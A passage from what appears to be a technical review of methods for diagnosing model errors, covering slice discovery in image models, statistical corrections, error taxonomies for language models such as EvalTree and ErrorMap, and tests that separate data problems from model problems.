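| Photos used for the check | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches compared with typical photos of the class | 73% | 49% | 35% |
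| Matches compared with the whole class | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Matches found by a stricter search, compared with the whole class | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The three methods come in the same order in every row, so that order is more trustworthy than any single percentage. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and these are easier for the model. The model detected the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top photos but in only 58% of all broccoli photos.

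Descriptions that fitted more of the photos on display were no more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06). Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses. The students also often disagreed. All three who saw a slice gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

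### Why a convincing slice can be wrong

Earlier researchers often judged a method by whether its slices looked coherent. Johnson and colleagues think the slices mislead because the methods select for errors. Suppose a model misses 20% of giraffes, whether or not there are people in the picture. The test set has 200 photos of giraffes with people, and the model misses 40 of them. A method that groups similar-looking errors might return 20 of the 200 photos, including 18 misses. Everyone who sees those 20 photos will say that the model fails on giraffes with people, and the description will fit all of them. But the model misses only 20% of the full 200, the same rate as for other giraffes.

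As with the night photos, someone has to look at the successes too before concluding that the model has a particular weakness. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for this step that takes a description and tries to find every example that matches it. SemSlicer can then be used to find examples for testing a hypothesis that came from slice discovery.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) argues for narrower groups because a broad one may hide several failures. For example, young men and men with rosy cheeks may form separate subgroups among the blond men whose hair color a model gets wrong. This is a good reason to describe failures more precisely, but each narrower description still needs to be tested on all the examples that fit it.

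Some of the students in the study wanted to look up more photos to check their descriptions. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) allows this for object detectors. An expert can type a description or select images, and the tool returns the matching slice with its scores. When it searches automatically, it first clusters the failures and then adds nearby correct detections, so that the slice's scores reflect successes as well.

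### Searching with text instead of images

The methods so far can find only failures that occur in the available images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limit by testing an image classifier on sentences. The method, DrML, works for classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. Since CLIP puts images and text in the same space, the classifier can process the embedding of "a photo of a duck in a forest" as if it were the embedding of an image. A user lists properties such as species and background, and the software generates sentences for every combination.

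This can work even though CLIP's text embeddings lie some distance from its image embeddings. The researchers found that the offset is nearly the same for every image-text pair, and perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another. They proved that, under these conditions, a linear classifier trained on images in a standard way ignores the offset.

They tried DrML on a bird classifier that had mostly seen waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and on a shape classifier that had seen only orange triangles and green squares:

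| Slice | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangles | 57% | 99.5% |

The text correctly pointed to the first four slices, but the last two were false alarms. The paper counts pink triangles as a correct find because the classifier never saw them in training, although its image results show that the classifier handles them almost perfectly. Sentences can therefore suggest failures that the test images don't cover, but someone still has to obtain a few real images to check for these failures before acting on them. Properties that are hard to put into words, such as texture and orientation, are also hard to test this way.

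### Starting from a list of properties

Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid having to name clusters by choosing the names first. Safety experts already list the conditions that matter for a self-driving car, such as a pedestrian's age and clothing color, and whether something blocks the view. CLIP labels every image for each condition, and SliceLine, an existing program for tabular data, searches the resulting table for subgroups where the model fails.

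CLIP's labels contain mistakes, which usually make a weak slice look stronger by mixing in examples that don't belong. The researchers check 60 images per property by hand to estimate CLIP's reliability and then correct the error rates. Let a be the model's error rate on images that CLIP labels "hat" and b its error rate on those labeled "no hat". Let p and q be the shares of those two labels that are right. The model's true error rate on people with hats is then

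(a·q − b·(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

With a = 35%, b = 5%, p = 60% and q = 98%, the corrected rate is about 56%. The formula assumes that, within each group, the model does equally well on the images CLIP labels correctly and those it labels incorrectly. The researchers found that this is not always true.

One test of the method used a general image classifier that should have recognized a person in each of about 200,000 celebrity photos. For women wearing hats, the estimated error rate was 38% with CLIP's labels and 61% after correction, compared with 69% with human labels. The correction can also overestimate the error rate. For people with hats and no beard, it gave 69% when the true rate was 51%.

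On the same task, Domino's top slice contained 64% of the model's misses. A single property is unlikely to explain so many failures, and the researchers found Domino's descriptions too generic to show what set the slice apart. Their own method always returns a usable description, but it can't find a weakness related to a property missing from the list.

### GH-ESD: testing hypotheses about parts of an image

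Object detectors pose a further problem, because one photo can contain ten cars that the model finds and one that it misses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple, therefore search for slices of individual objects instead of whole images. Their method has three steps:

1. **State hypotheses.** A language model lists reasons why a detector might fail at the task. A vision-language model also describes a sample of image regions, and a language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".
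2. **Ground them in the image.** For each object or false detection, a vision-language model receives the box around it and decides whether the hypothesis fits. The score is e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)), where the two z values are the model's raw scores for answering yes and no.
3. **Test them.** The software keeps objects that score above 0.5 and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It fits straight lines to successive stretches of the ranked objects and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

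In one example, the test accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors followed no consistent trend.

The researchers built a benchmark from over 12,000 public images. Three experienced researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, and defined 42 slices. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the slices. The main score is the share of a method's ten best matches for a slice that belong to that slice.

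GH-ESD scored 0.73 on the detection slices and 0.81 on the segmentation slices. HiBug2, an earlier method that tags each object and searches combinations of tags, scored 0.63 on the detection slices. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" don't record what is blocking the bicycle. GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations. A language model judged that 74% of the hypotheses matched a defined slice, compared with 36% of the tag combinations.

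The benchmark is easier than real use because its makers replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for objects outside the defined slices. This removed the scattered errors that can make a group look like a systematic failure when it isn't one, so the scores don't measure how often GH-ESD would wrongly flag groups on an ordinary model.

The researchers also fine-tuned a detector with extra weight on images that probably showed a bicycle behind a person. Its bicycle score rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle photos. But the weighted run used a learning rate five times higher, which may explain some of the improvement.

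### Some slices look bad by chance

A program that checks thousands of slices will find some that look weak by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% on every slice. A random slice of 50 examples has about a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more errors, at least twice the expected number. About four out of 162 such slices will look this bad, as will about 90 out of 3,666.

GH-ESD's slope test can have the same problem because it takes the steepest of many slopes, some of which may be based on as few as five objects. A version that used rank correlation and corrected for the number of hypotheses performed about equally well.

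*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced a search program for tables called Slice Finder, compares three such corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of slices. It is strict. With 3,666 slices of 50 examples and a total risk of 5%, a slice would need at least 17 errors, so the test would usually miss one with a true error rate of 25%.
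- **Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it reports, which lets more real ones through.
- **Alpha-investing** starts with a small budget of risk, spends some on each test and earns some back with each discovery. Slice Finder uses it because its search tests the most promising slices first.

No correction works properly if the software tests only the best-looking candidate subgroups, on the same data it used to pick them. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) notes that many existing methods can propose candidates, as long as testing is a separate step. A team can search for candidates in one part of its data and test them on another, much as Ng's Blackbox set guards against overfitting to errors that people have read.

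The split also makes the correction less strict, because only the candidates that reach the second part count as tests. If the search produces ten slices and the team checks each on 50 fresh examples, the Bonferroni threshold is 12 errors instead of 17, and a slice with a true error rate of 25% will pass more often than not.

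## Using language models to name and classify errors

When the inputs are text, a language model can do slice discovery by reading them all and naming the groups. It can also read the wrong answers and describe the mistake in each.

The same failure can look different depending on whether an engineer sorts the model's inputs or its outputs. Sorting inputs shows which tasks are hard for the model, such as trigonometry questions, while sorting outputs shows what went wrong, such as the model solving the problem but leaving out part of the answer.

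### EvalTree: which questions are hard

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, proposed a method that turns a benchmark into a tree of capabilities:

1. A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase naming the skill it requires, without details of the question.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a vector.
3. A clustering program splits the vectors into two to ten groups, choosing the number that gives the most compact and best-separated groups. It then splits each group in the same way until no good split remains.
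4. Starting from the individual questions and working up, a language model describes each group by summarizing the descriptions of its subgroups.

None of these steps uses the tested model's answers. EvalTree then computes that model's accuracy on each group. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those about analyzing geometric figures with trigonometry.

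To list the weaknesses, the user sets a threshold, such as 40% accuracy. For each group, a binomial test gives the chance of seeing so few correct answers if the true accuracy were 40%. If that chance is below 5%, the group counts as weak. A group of 20 questions counts as weak if the model answers three or fewer correctly, and a group of 100 if it answers 31 or fewer correctly.

A weak group goes on the list only if all its subgroups with at least 20 questions are weak too. Otherwise the search continues inside the subgroups. For example, this keeps "algebra" off the list if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic. The researchers do not correct for testing many groups at once, and leave users to account for that when setting the threshold.

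The EvalTree paper compares its method with two earlier ones. TextDiff prompts a language model with 50 questions that the evaluated model failed and 50 that it solved, to get a list of 20 possible weaknesses. QualEval produces a single list of 20 skills and assigns each question to two of them. Both methods then pick the entries on which the evaluated model has the lowest accuracy.

For one test, the researchers wrote ten weaknesses for MATH and simulated the results of a model that had them. The simulated model had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary question, and each weakness that a question involved cut the chance to a fifth. When each method listed ten weaknesses, the results were:

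| Method | Precision: how much of what it flagged was truly weak | Recall: how much of the true weakness it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% |
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% |
| QualEval | 35% | nearly 100% |

TextDiff and QualEval named broad topics that covered much more than the planted weaknesses. The test somewhat favors EvalTree, which sorts by topic, because the simulated model's failures were also set by topic. Real models also fail in ways that have little to do with topic.

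### Training on the weaknesses EvalTree finds

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether EvalTree's list of weaknesses helps to improve a model. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B for MATH and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B for DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming. For each model, GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new questions with answers, each aimed at a weakness chosen at random from the list. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same number of examples, guided by TextDiff's list, QualEval's list, or a general description such as "general mathematical reasoning". Another comparison used questions taken directly from the benchmark's development portion.

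| Training data | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| Guided by EvalTree | 52.4% | 36.9% |
| Guided by EvalTree with a different clustering method | 52.9% | 33.4% |

EvalTree's data gave the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, slightly higher than even real benchmark questions gave. On MATH, it raised accuracy by 3.7 points, 2.5 times as much as the general description, whose gain was therefore about 1.5 points. These figures are averages over five training runs. On DS-1000, changing only how the program built the tree cut the gain from 7.7 points to 4.2, so much of the benefit depended on a technical choice that a user would have little reason to question.

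A later comparison found a smaller advantage. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on about 1,000 examples each and tested them on separate benchmarks in law and finance. Data guided by EvalTree beat data based on randomly chosen questions in five of the eight combinations of model and field, and lost in three. The average advantage was 0.7 points.

CRAFT, the researchers' own method, beat random data in all eight cases, by 3.1 points on average. It builds its tree from grading criteria, such as "the response cites the controlling statute", instead of whole questions, so one long answer can count as a success at one skill and a failure at another. The researchers tested each trained model more than once but do not report repeating the training, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

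*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether EvalTree's weak groups stay weak on new questions. It used five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and four benchmarks, building each tree on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did worse on the weak groups than overall, but in nine of those the gap was under three points. EvalTree lists weak groups in an order set by the program's path through the tree. *TIDE* treated that order as a ranking of weaknesses and found that it often failed to hold, which is little evidence about EvalTree.

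In TIDE, a language model proposes several ways to split the questions, and the program keeps the one that best separates the tested models' successes from their failures. When Chen and colleagues chose among the same proposals at random, the gap between the weak groups and the overall score fell from 13.6 points to 1.5. The language model easily produced groups that sounded sensible, but few of them marked a real weakness.

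A low score on a group can also come from the grading. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a group about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of the requests in that group were toxic. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time, so GPT-4 lost votes by refusing.

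### ErrorMap: what went wrong in the answer

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong answers instead. Its program, ErrorMap, gives an analyst model the question, the wrong answer, the stored answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The other models' answers help because the stored answer is often just a number or a letter.

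The analyst lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error and writes a summary and a short label, such as "Causal Misinterpretation". Like the human readers who note only the first failure in a trace, it ignores later mistakes, which may be independent of the first.

Next, a language model groups the labels into categories, revising the categories as it reads more batches, and assigns each label to one category. It repeats the process inside each category, up to three levels deep. For example, "computation error" contains "formula misapplication error", which contains "spatial geometry error".

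The researchers ran ErrorMap on results from 83 models and 35 datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, programming and tool use. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. The result is ErrorAtlas, a fixed taxonomy with 17 top-level categories that other teams can apply without building their own. These are the five most common, with their shares on three difficult question-answering benchmarks for comparison:

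| Category | All datasets | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |

The shares depend heavily on the choice of datasets, so they do not describe language models in general. They may also give each dataset equal weight. If every error counted equally, 9.1% of 7,000 would be about 640 logical reasoning errors, but the paper reports 947 on the three benchmarks alone.

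ErrorMap can also compare two models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on average across five benchmarks, and made notably fewer computation and incomplete-reasoning errors. A customer whose work involves little calculation might therefore save money by choosing Flash.

For MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, ErrorMap built a separate taxonomy of five categories. The benchmark's creators had classified GPT-4o's errors by hand and found that 39% were reasoning errors, 35% were gaps in knowledge and 12% were miscalculations. ErrorMap's breakdown was similar, though the two may have classified individual errors differently.

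### One wrong answer, two diagnoses

An example from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues shows how the methods differ. The task is to find the positive integers that solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The reference answer is (10, 10, 1), (10, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 10). Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tried 12, 11 and 10 as the largest number, found the solution, wrote out all three orders, and then gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer.

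| | EvalTree | ErrorMap |
|---|---|---|
| What the language model reads | The question and its solution | The question, the wrong answer and correct answers |
| Diagnosis | A failure at a skill such as "finding integer solutions to equations" | "Incomplete solution set", a missing required element |
| Repair it suggests | More training problems in number theory | An instruction to list every solution |

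Nobody ran EvalTree on this question, so its column shows what the method would produce. ErrorMap's diagnosis is more useful here because the model had already done the mathematics. EvalTree would be more useful if the model failed on many similar questions for different reasons.

ErrorMap's diagnosis is still incomplete. The analyst also faulted the model for not trying numbers below 10 as the largest of the three. That gap comes earlier in the response than the missing orders, but the earliest flaw is not always the one that made the answer wrong. Here, the gap did no harm because only 9 remained to be tried, since three cubes of 8 add up to just 1,536, and 9 gives no solution.

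The label "incomplete solution set" also doesn't explain why the model dropped two of the orders, because it fits three possible explanations. The model may have treated the orders as the same solution, since it had assumed early on that a ≥ b ≥ c. It may tend to put a single result in the final answer box. Or the question may be at fault for not stating that each order counts separately.

### How reliable the labels are

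The main accuracy figures for ErrorMap come from another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91% of the individual diagnoses. When it had to choose between an error's assigned category and a random other one, it chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This second test is easy because the random category is often obviously wrong, as when the choice is between a miscalculation and an unjustified refusal.

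The labels were less stable. The researchers reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 of the resulting labels with the originals by hand. The new label expressed the same underlying idea in 45% of cases, differed in specificity in 30%, and named a different error in 25%.

The categories were more stable than the labels on individual errors. With a reworded prompt and a larger sample, 88% of them reappeared, but only 52% did with a smaller analyst model and half the original sample. A team can therefore be more confident that a common category exists than that any one error is labeled correctly.

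Changing the language model that classifies the errors can also change the counts. *GRACE* (2026), which sorts errors in step-by-step reasoning about documents, replaced a Qwen model with one from Google's Gemma family for this task. Most categories kept similar shares, but "reversed reasoning" fell from 25.7% of the errors in its group to 13.3%.

Studies found that models often agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model and two people mark which of 17 error types occurred in each of 42 agent runs. The model agreed with the people 88.0% of the time on average, and the people agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, as with the two readers tagging blurry pictures.

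Agreement is lower on some other tasks. In *METC* (2026), people and language models judged whether software had correctly labeled grammar corrections in English and German. Models agreed with people on 62% to 71% of the labels, and people agreed with each other on about 65%. On a task about regional Chinese expressions, *RegioZH* (2026) reports 84% agreement between people and a majority vote of three models, with a kappa of 0.74.

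Results were less favorable for translation errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on most measures, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception for mistranslations and major errors, where it agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

### Why a plausible label may miss the cause

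If a language model's error labels agree with people's, the model can replace a typical human annotator. Both may still be wrong about the cause of an error, because they usually judge by reading the same text.

The analyst and the model under test may also make some of the same errors, since they learned from much of the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from different companies about the features of writing systems and found similar biases in all four, which it attributes to their training text. An analyst that has learned the same falsehood as the model it examines could accept the faulty step and mark a correct one as the error. A second model checking the analyst might do the same.

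ErrorMap reduces this risk by supplying correct answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that using language models to analyze language models is somewhat circular. They argue that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, but accept that this may not always be true.

The analyst also has only the model's written output to work with. ErrorMap has nothing to analyze when a model gives an answer without reasoning. Even when the model writes out its reasoning, that text may omit what produced the answer, or justify an answer that the model reached in another way.

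A better test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) did this for models that seemed to rely on irrelevant details of a patient's record. Clinicians judged whether the evidence looked suspicious, and the researchers then removed it, left the rest of the case unchanged and scored the same diagnoses again. In one case, removing a mention of the patient's history of myasthenia gravis sharply reduced the model's preference for that diagnosis. But among correctly diagnosed cases where a "no travel" entry seemed to strongly influence the model, removing the entry strongly changed the preference in only 11.6%.

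*CausalFlow* (2026) applies the same principle to agents, counting a step as a cause only if replacing it can turn the failure into a success. Even a cause that passes such a test may apply to only one model. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tested agents on security tasks and found that Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it discovered a key piece of information. Gemini 3.7 usually got past that point but often failed later, so a repair designed for the older model would have done little for the newer one.

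## Tests that separate data problems from model problems

The 60 errors on night photos were consistent with several causes, each needing a different repair. Rereading the errors would not show which cause was responsible, so a team needs a test that either compares the model's results on different data or changes something and measures the effect.

### Comparing error rates on different data

Ng's test starts from the attainable error, the lowest error rate any system could reach, which he usually estimates from how well people do. If an experienced doctor misreads 5% of X-rays and a team of doctors misreads 2%, the attainable error is at most 2%. He compares the attainable error with the model's error on three sets of data: the training set, a "training dev" set of similar examples that the model did not train on, and the development set, which should resemble the data the model will be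 used on.

The cat detector that trained on website pictures and did badly in a phone app might have these error rates:

| Data | Error | Rise | What the rise suggests | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable error | 1% | | | |
| Website pictures used in training | 2% | 1 point | The model does not fit its training data well enough (avoidable bias) | A larger model, a different architecture, better input features |
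| Other website pictures | 2.5% | 0.5 points | The model fits its training examples too closely (variance) | More training data, or limits on how closely the model can fit it |
| Phone photos | 9% | 6.5 points | The training data differ from the data in use (data mismatch) | Training data that look more like phone photos |

Most of the error comes from the mismatch. Without the training dev set, the team would see only that error rises from 2% to 9%. The team might blame overfitting and collect more website pictures, which would address only the half-point rise.

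A wrong estimate of the attainable error can also mislead the team. In another of Ng's examples, a speech recognizer has 15% error on the training set and 30% on the development set. If the team assumes that a perfect system would make no errors, the training error and the gap between the two sets look like equally large problems. But if 14% of the clips are too noisy for anyone to understand, only one point of the training error is avoidable, and the team should work on the 15-point gap.

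Phone photos may also be harder to judge. Ng suggests measuring how well people do on them too. If people misjudged 6% of the phone photos and 1% of the website pictures, five of the 6.5 points would reflect harder photos, and more matching training data would not remove them. Small gaps may also be due to chance. With 1,000 examples in each set, the difference between error rates of 2% and 2.5% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

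After the comparison, the team still has to read the errors to find out which property differs. Ng describes a speech recognizer that was trained mostly on clips from quiet rooms and fails mostly on clips recorded in cars. If the training set contains a few car clips, the team can check the diagnosis before collecting more. Good results on those clips but bad results on unseen ones suggest that more car data would help.

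The team can also plot a learning curve by training copies of the model on, say, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 examples and measuring the development error of each. If the curve has flattened, more data of the same kind will not get the model to its target.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A more direct test is to give the model a few examples of the kind it fails on and see whether it learns. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, developed this test for challenge sets, which researchers build to expose weaknesses in models that do well on standard benchmarks. They fine-tuned a trained model on a small part of a challenge set, then measured it on the rest of that set and on the original test set. They distinguished three outcomes:

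- The model catches up on the challenge set and stays as good on the original one. It could handle such examples all along, but its training data lacked them.
- Neither score changes. The model cannot adapt, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
- The model gets worse on the original test set. The two sets conflict in some way, for example because one contains a giveaway that the other lacks.

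Five of the six challenge sets concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Liu and colleagues tried two models on each task:

| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the second sentence | Gap closed, original score held |
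| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the second sentence | Gap closed, original score held |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the first sentence | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Gap closed, original score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the paragraph | About 60% of the gap closed, original score fell |

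On the word overlap and negation sets, one model needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap. That is less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, so the missing examples were easy to make up for.

The lack of change on the other two sets is weaker evidence of a fault in the model. Liu and colleagues used at most 1,000 challenge examples, and a model that learns nothing from 1,000 might still learn from 100,000. One of the models had started only 2.5 points worse on the length set, so it had little to recover. The spelling result is more convincing because the researchers also tried a version of the model that reads words letter by letter, and it did no better. The problem was therefore not only that the model treated misspelled words as unknown.

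### Why a closed gap can mislead

A model can also close the gap by learning a cue peculiar to the challenge set. It seems unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that it had no need to. Three rules that involve no calculation correctly label 82% of the numerical set:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
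2. If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neither".
3. If only the first sentence contains one, answer "follows".

Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw. The misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can learn to ignore the end of the paragraph. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this by shuffling the sentences. They fine-tuned a small model on 700 of the challenge examples and scored how closely the wording of its answers matched the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose by 10.3 points on the usual version but by only 4.9 on the shuffled one, so about half of the improvement seems to depend on the sentence's position. They don't mention keeping the 700 examples out of the test, so memorized answers may account for some of both gains.

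Fine-tuning worked better with the 500 examples where the model's answers had varied most in quality over five rounds of training. This raised the shuffled score by 7 points, but the model lost nearly 3 points on ordinary SQuAD questions and on a separate trivia benchmark.

The choice of fine-tuning examples can also make the original score fall for uninteresting reasons. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model that judges whether a statement follows from a table of facts, contradicts it, or does neither. They used 100 statements that they had edited, for instance by changing a date. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58% on edits that reversed the correct answer, but fell from 75% to 67% on the main original test set. They concluded that the model had relied on quirks of the original data that the edited statements did not share.

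Their other figures suggest a simpler explanation for much of the loss: the correct answer for an edited statement was never "neither". On original statements where the correct answer was also "follows" or "contradicts", accuracy fell by only about one point, so most of the loss must have come from the "neither" cases. Liu and colleagues had warned that a challenge set with lopsided labels can cause this. Lopsided labels don't explain the result of a second experiment, in which Gupta and colleagues changed the facts in the tables and accuracy on the original "follows" and "contradicts" cases also fell, from 72% to 66%.

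### Correcting one type of error at a time

Another test corrects one part of a system's output, leaves the rest unchanged and recomputes the score. *A General Toolbox for Identifying Object Detection Errors* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) introduces TIDE, a program that does this for object detectors. It is unrelated to the method of the same name for grouping language model questions.

The usual score for a detector is average precision. The scoring program ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each point it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over the object classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. A box is right if it has the correct class and the area it shares with the object's true box is at least half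 of the total area the two boxes cover.

TIDE sorts the errors into six types and corrects each type separately. Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, scores 61.8 on COCO, a set of everyday photos. The corrections would raise that score by these amounts:

| Error type | Definition | Correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | The box fits an object of another class | Change the class | 3.40 |
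| Badly placed box | Right class, but an overlap of only 10% to 50% | Move the box | 6.65 |
| Both | Wrong class and an overlap of 10% to 50% | Delete the box | 1.18 |
| Duplicate | A better box has already matched the object | Delete the box | 0.19 |
| Background | An overlap of less than 10% with any object | Delete the box | 3.96 |
| Missed object | No box of the first two types covers the object | Leave the object out of the count | 7.53 |

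The gains are ceilings like those in Ng's spreadsheet, but they give more weight to confident mistakes because these lower the score more. They can also reveal side effects. When developers changed how Mask R-CNN ranks its object outlines, the overall score rose by only 0.2 points. TIDE showed that the change had worked as intended, reducing the points lost to badly placed outlines from 9.3 to 7.8. But the losses from wrong classes, background detections and missed objects had all risen, which canceled most of the benefit.

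TIDE assumes that the stored boxes are correct. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors and found that bad annotations caused 50 of them. In one photo, for example, the annotators had left some donuts unlabeled. Bad annotations also caused 30 of the 100 most confident placement errors. Part of each gain in the table therefore measures faults in the data set, which no change to the detector would fix.

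Quantifying an error type doesn't identify its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced most of the errors that TIDE labels as placement errors to the component that assigns classes. A team relying on the label alone would have worked on the component that draws the boxes instead.

A repair can also affect more than one type of error. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) used TIDE to compare two repairs for a detector whose training labels were incomplete and badly placed. Adding the missing labels reduced missed objects, as expected. Correcting the placement of the boxes greatly reduced placement errors and also reduced missed objects.

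### Why separate gains do not add up

Correcting each of the six error types separately gives Mask R-CNN gains that add up to 22.91 points. Correcting all six together would close its full 38.2-point gap to a perfect score, because each correction raises the score more once the others are in place.

Suppose a detector finds half of the objects, and half of its boxes are wrong at every level of confidence. Its precision-recall curve is a flat line at 50% precision that stops at 50% recall, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 out of 100. Deleting the wrong boxes doubles the precision, and leaving the missed objects out of the count doubles the recall. Either correction alone raises the score to 50, a gain of 25 points, but both together raise it to 100, a gain of 75.

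An older program for COCO avoids this by making the corrections one after another, so that the gains add up exactly. But the result then depends on the order, and the errors corrected last look the most important. The program corrects background errors second to last. When Bolya and colleagues swapped background errors with class errors in the order, the apparent contribution of background errors shrank drastically. They recommend measuring every correction from the detector's original results, because no team will ever have a detector with only one type of error left.

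### Replacing one stage of a pipeline

The same test works for a system with several stages. In Ng's example, a detector crops each cat out of a photo, and a classifier then predicts its breed. If the system misses a Siamese cat, the team draws the correct box by hand and runs the classifier on the new crop. The detector is at fault if the answer is now right, and the classifier is at fault if it is still wrong.

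Here the separate gains can add up to more than the total number of errors. Suppose that, of 100 errors, 60 can be fixed only by a perfect crop, 20 only by a perfect classifier, 15 by either, and five only by both together. A perfect detector would then fix 75 errors and a perfect classifier 35, which makes 110. Under Ng's rule, only 25 errors would be attributed to the classifier, because the perfect crop is tested first and the 15 shared errors are assigned to the detector. Ng notes that checking the parts of a self-driving car in a different order can slightly change the results, but he considers either order a good enough guide.

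A pipeline can also fail when every stage works well. For example, a self-driving car's planner might choose routes using only a list of nearby cars and pedestrians. If it does as well as a person given the same list, but worse than a person who can see the road, the list must be missing something. In Ng's example, the list lacks lane markings, so the team needs to add a stage that detects them.

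*Know It, Act on It* (2026) applied the test to an assistant that searches past conversations for a user's preferences. The researchers studied 722 cases in which the assistant could state a preference when asked but did not act on it. They first replaced the search results with the right passage of conversation. If that fixed the answer, the search had failed. If it didn't, they stated the preference outright. If the answer was then correct, the model had failed to extract the preference from the passage. If it was still wrong, the model had failed to apply a preference it had been given. More than half of the errors were extraction failures, which a better search engine would not fix. Researchers can test an agent similarly by editing one step and rerunning the rest.

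Some systems score many possible outputs and search for the best one. Ng offers a quick way to tell whether the search or the scoring caused an error. Suppose a speech recognizer transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If the correct sentence scores higher than the output, the search failed to find it; otherwise, the scoring is wrong.

### Missing knowledge or failure to use it

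A language model that gets a legal question wrong may not know the rule, or may know it but apply it badly. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *KLEAR* by giving models the relevant knowledge. They wrote 287 multiple-choice questions in Korean. The simpler ones require the model to judge whether a case meets the condition of a single rule, and the harder ones require it to decide which of several competing rules applies. Eight models answered each question three times: without help, with three relevant facts, and with those facts plus statements about how they relate, such as which rule is the exception.

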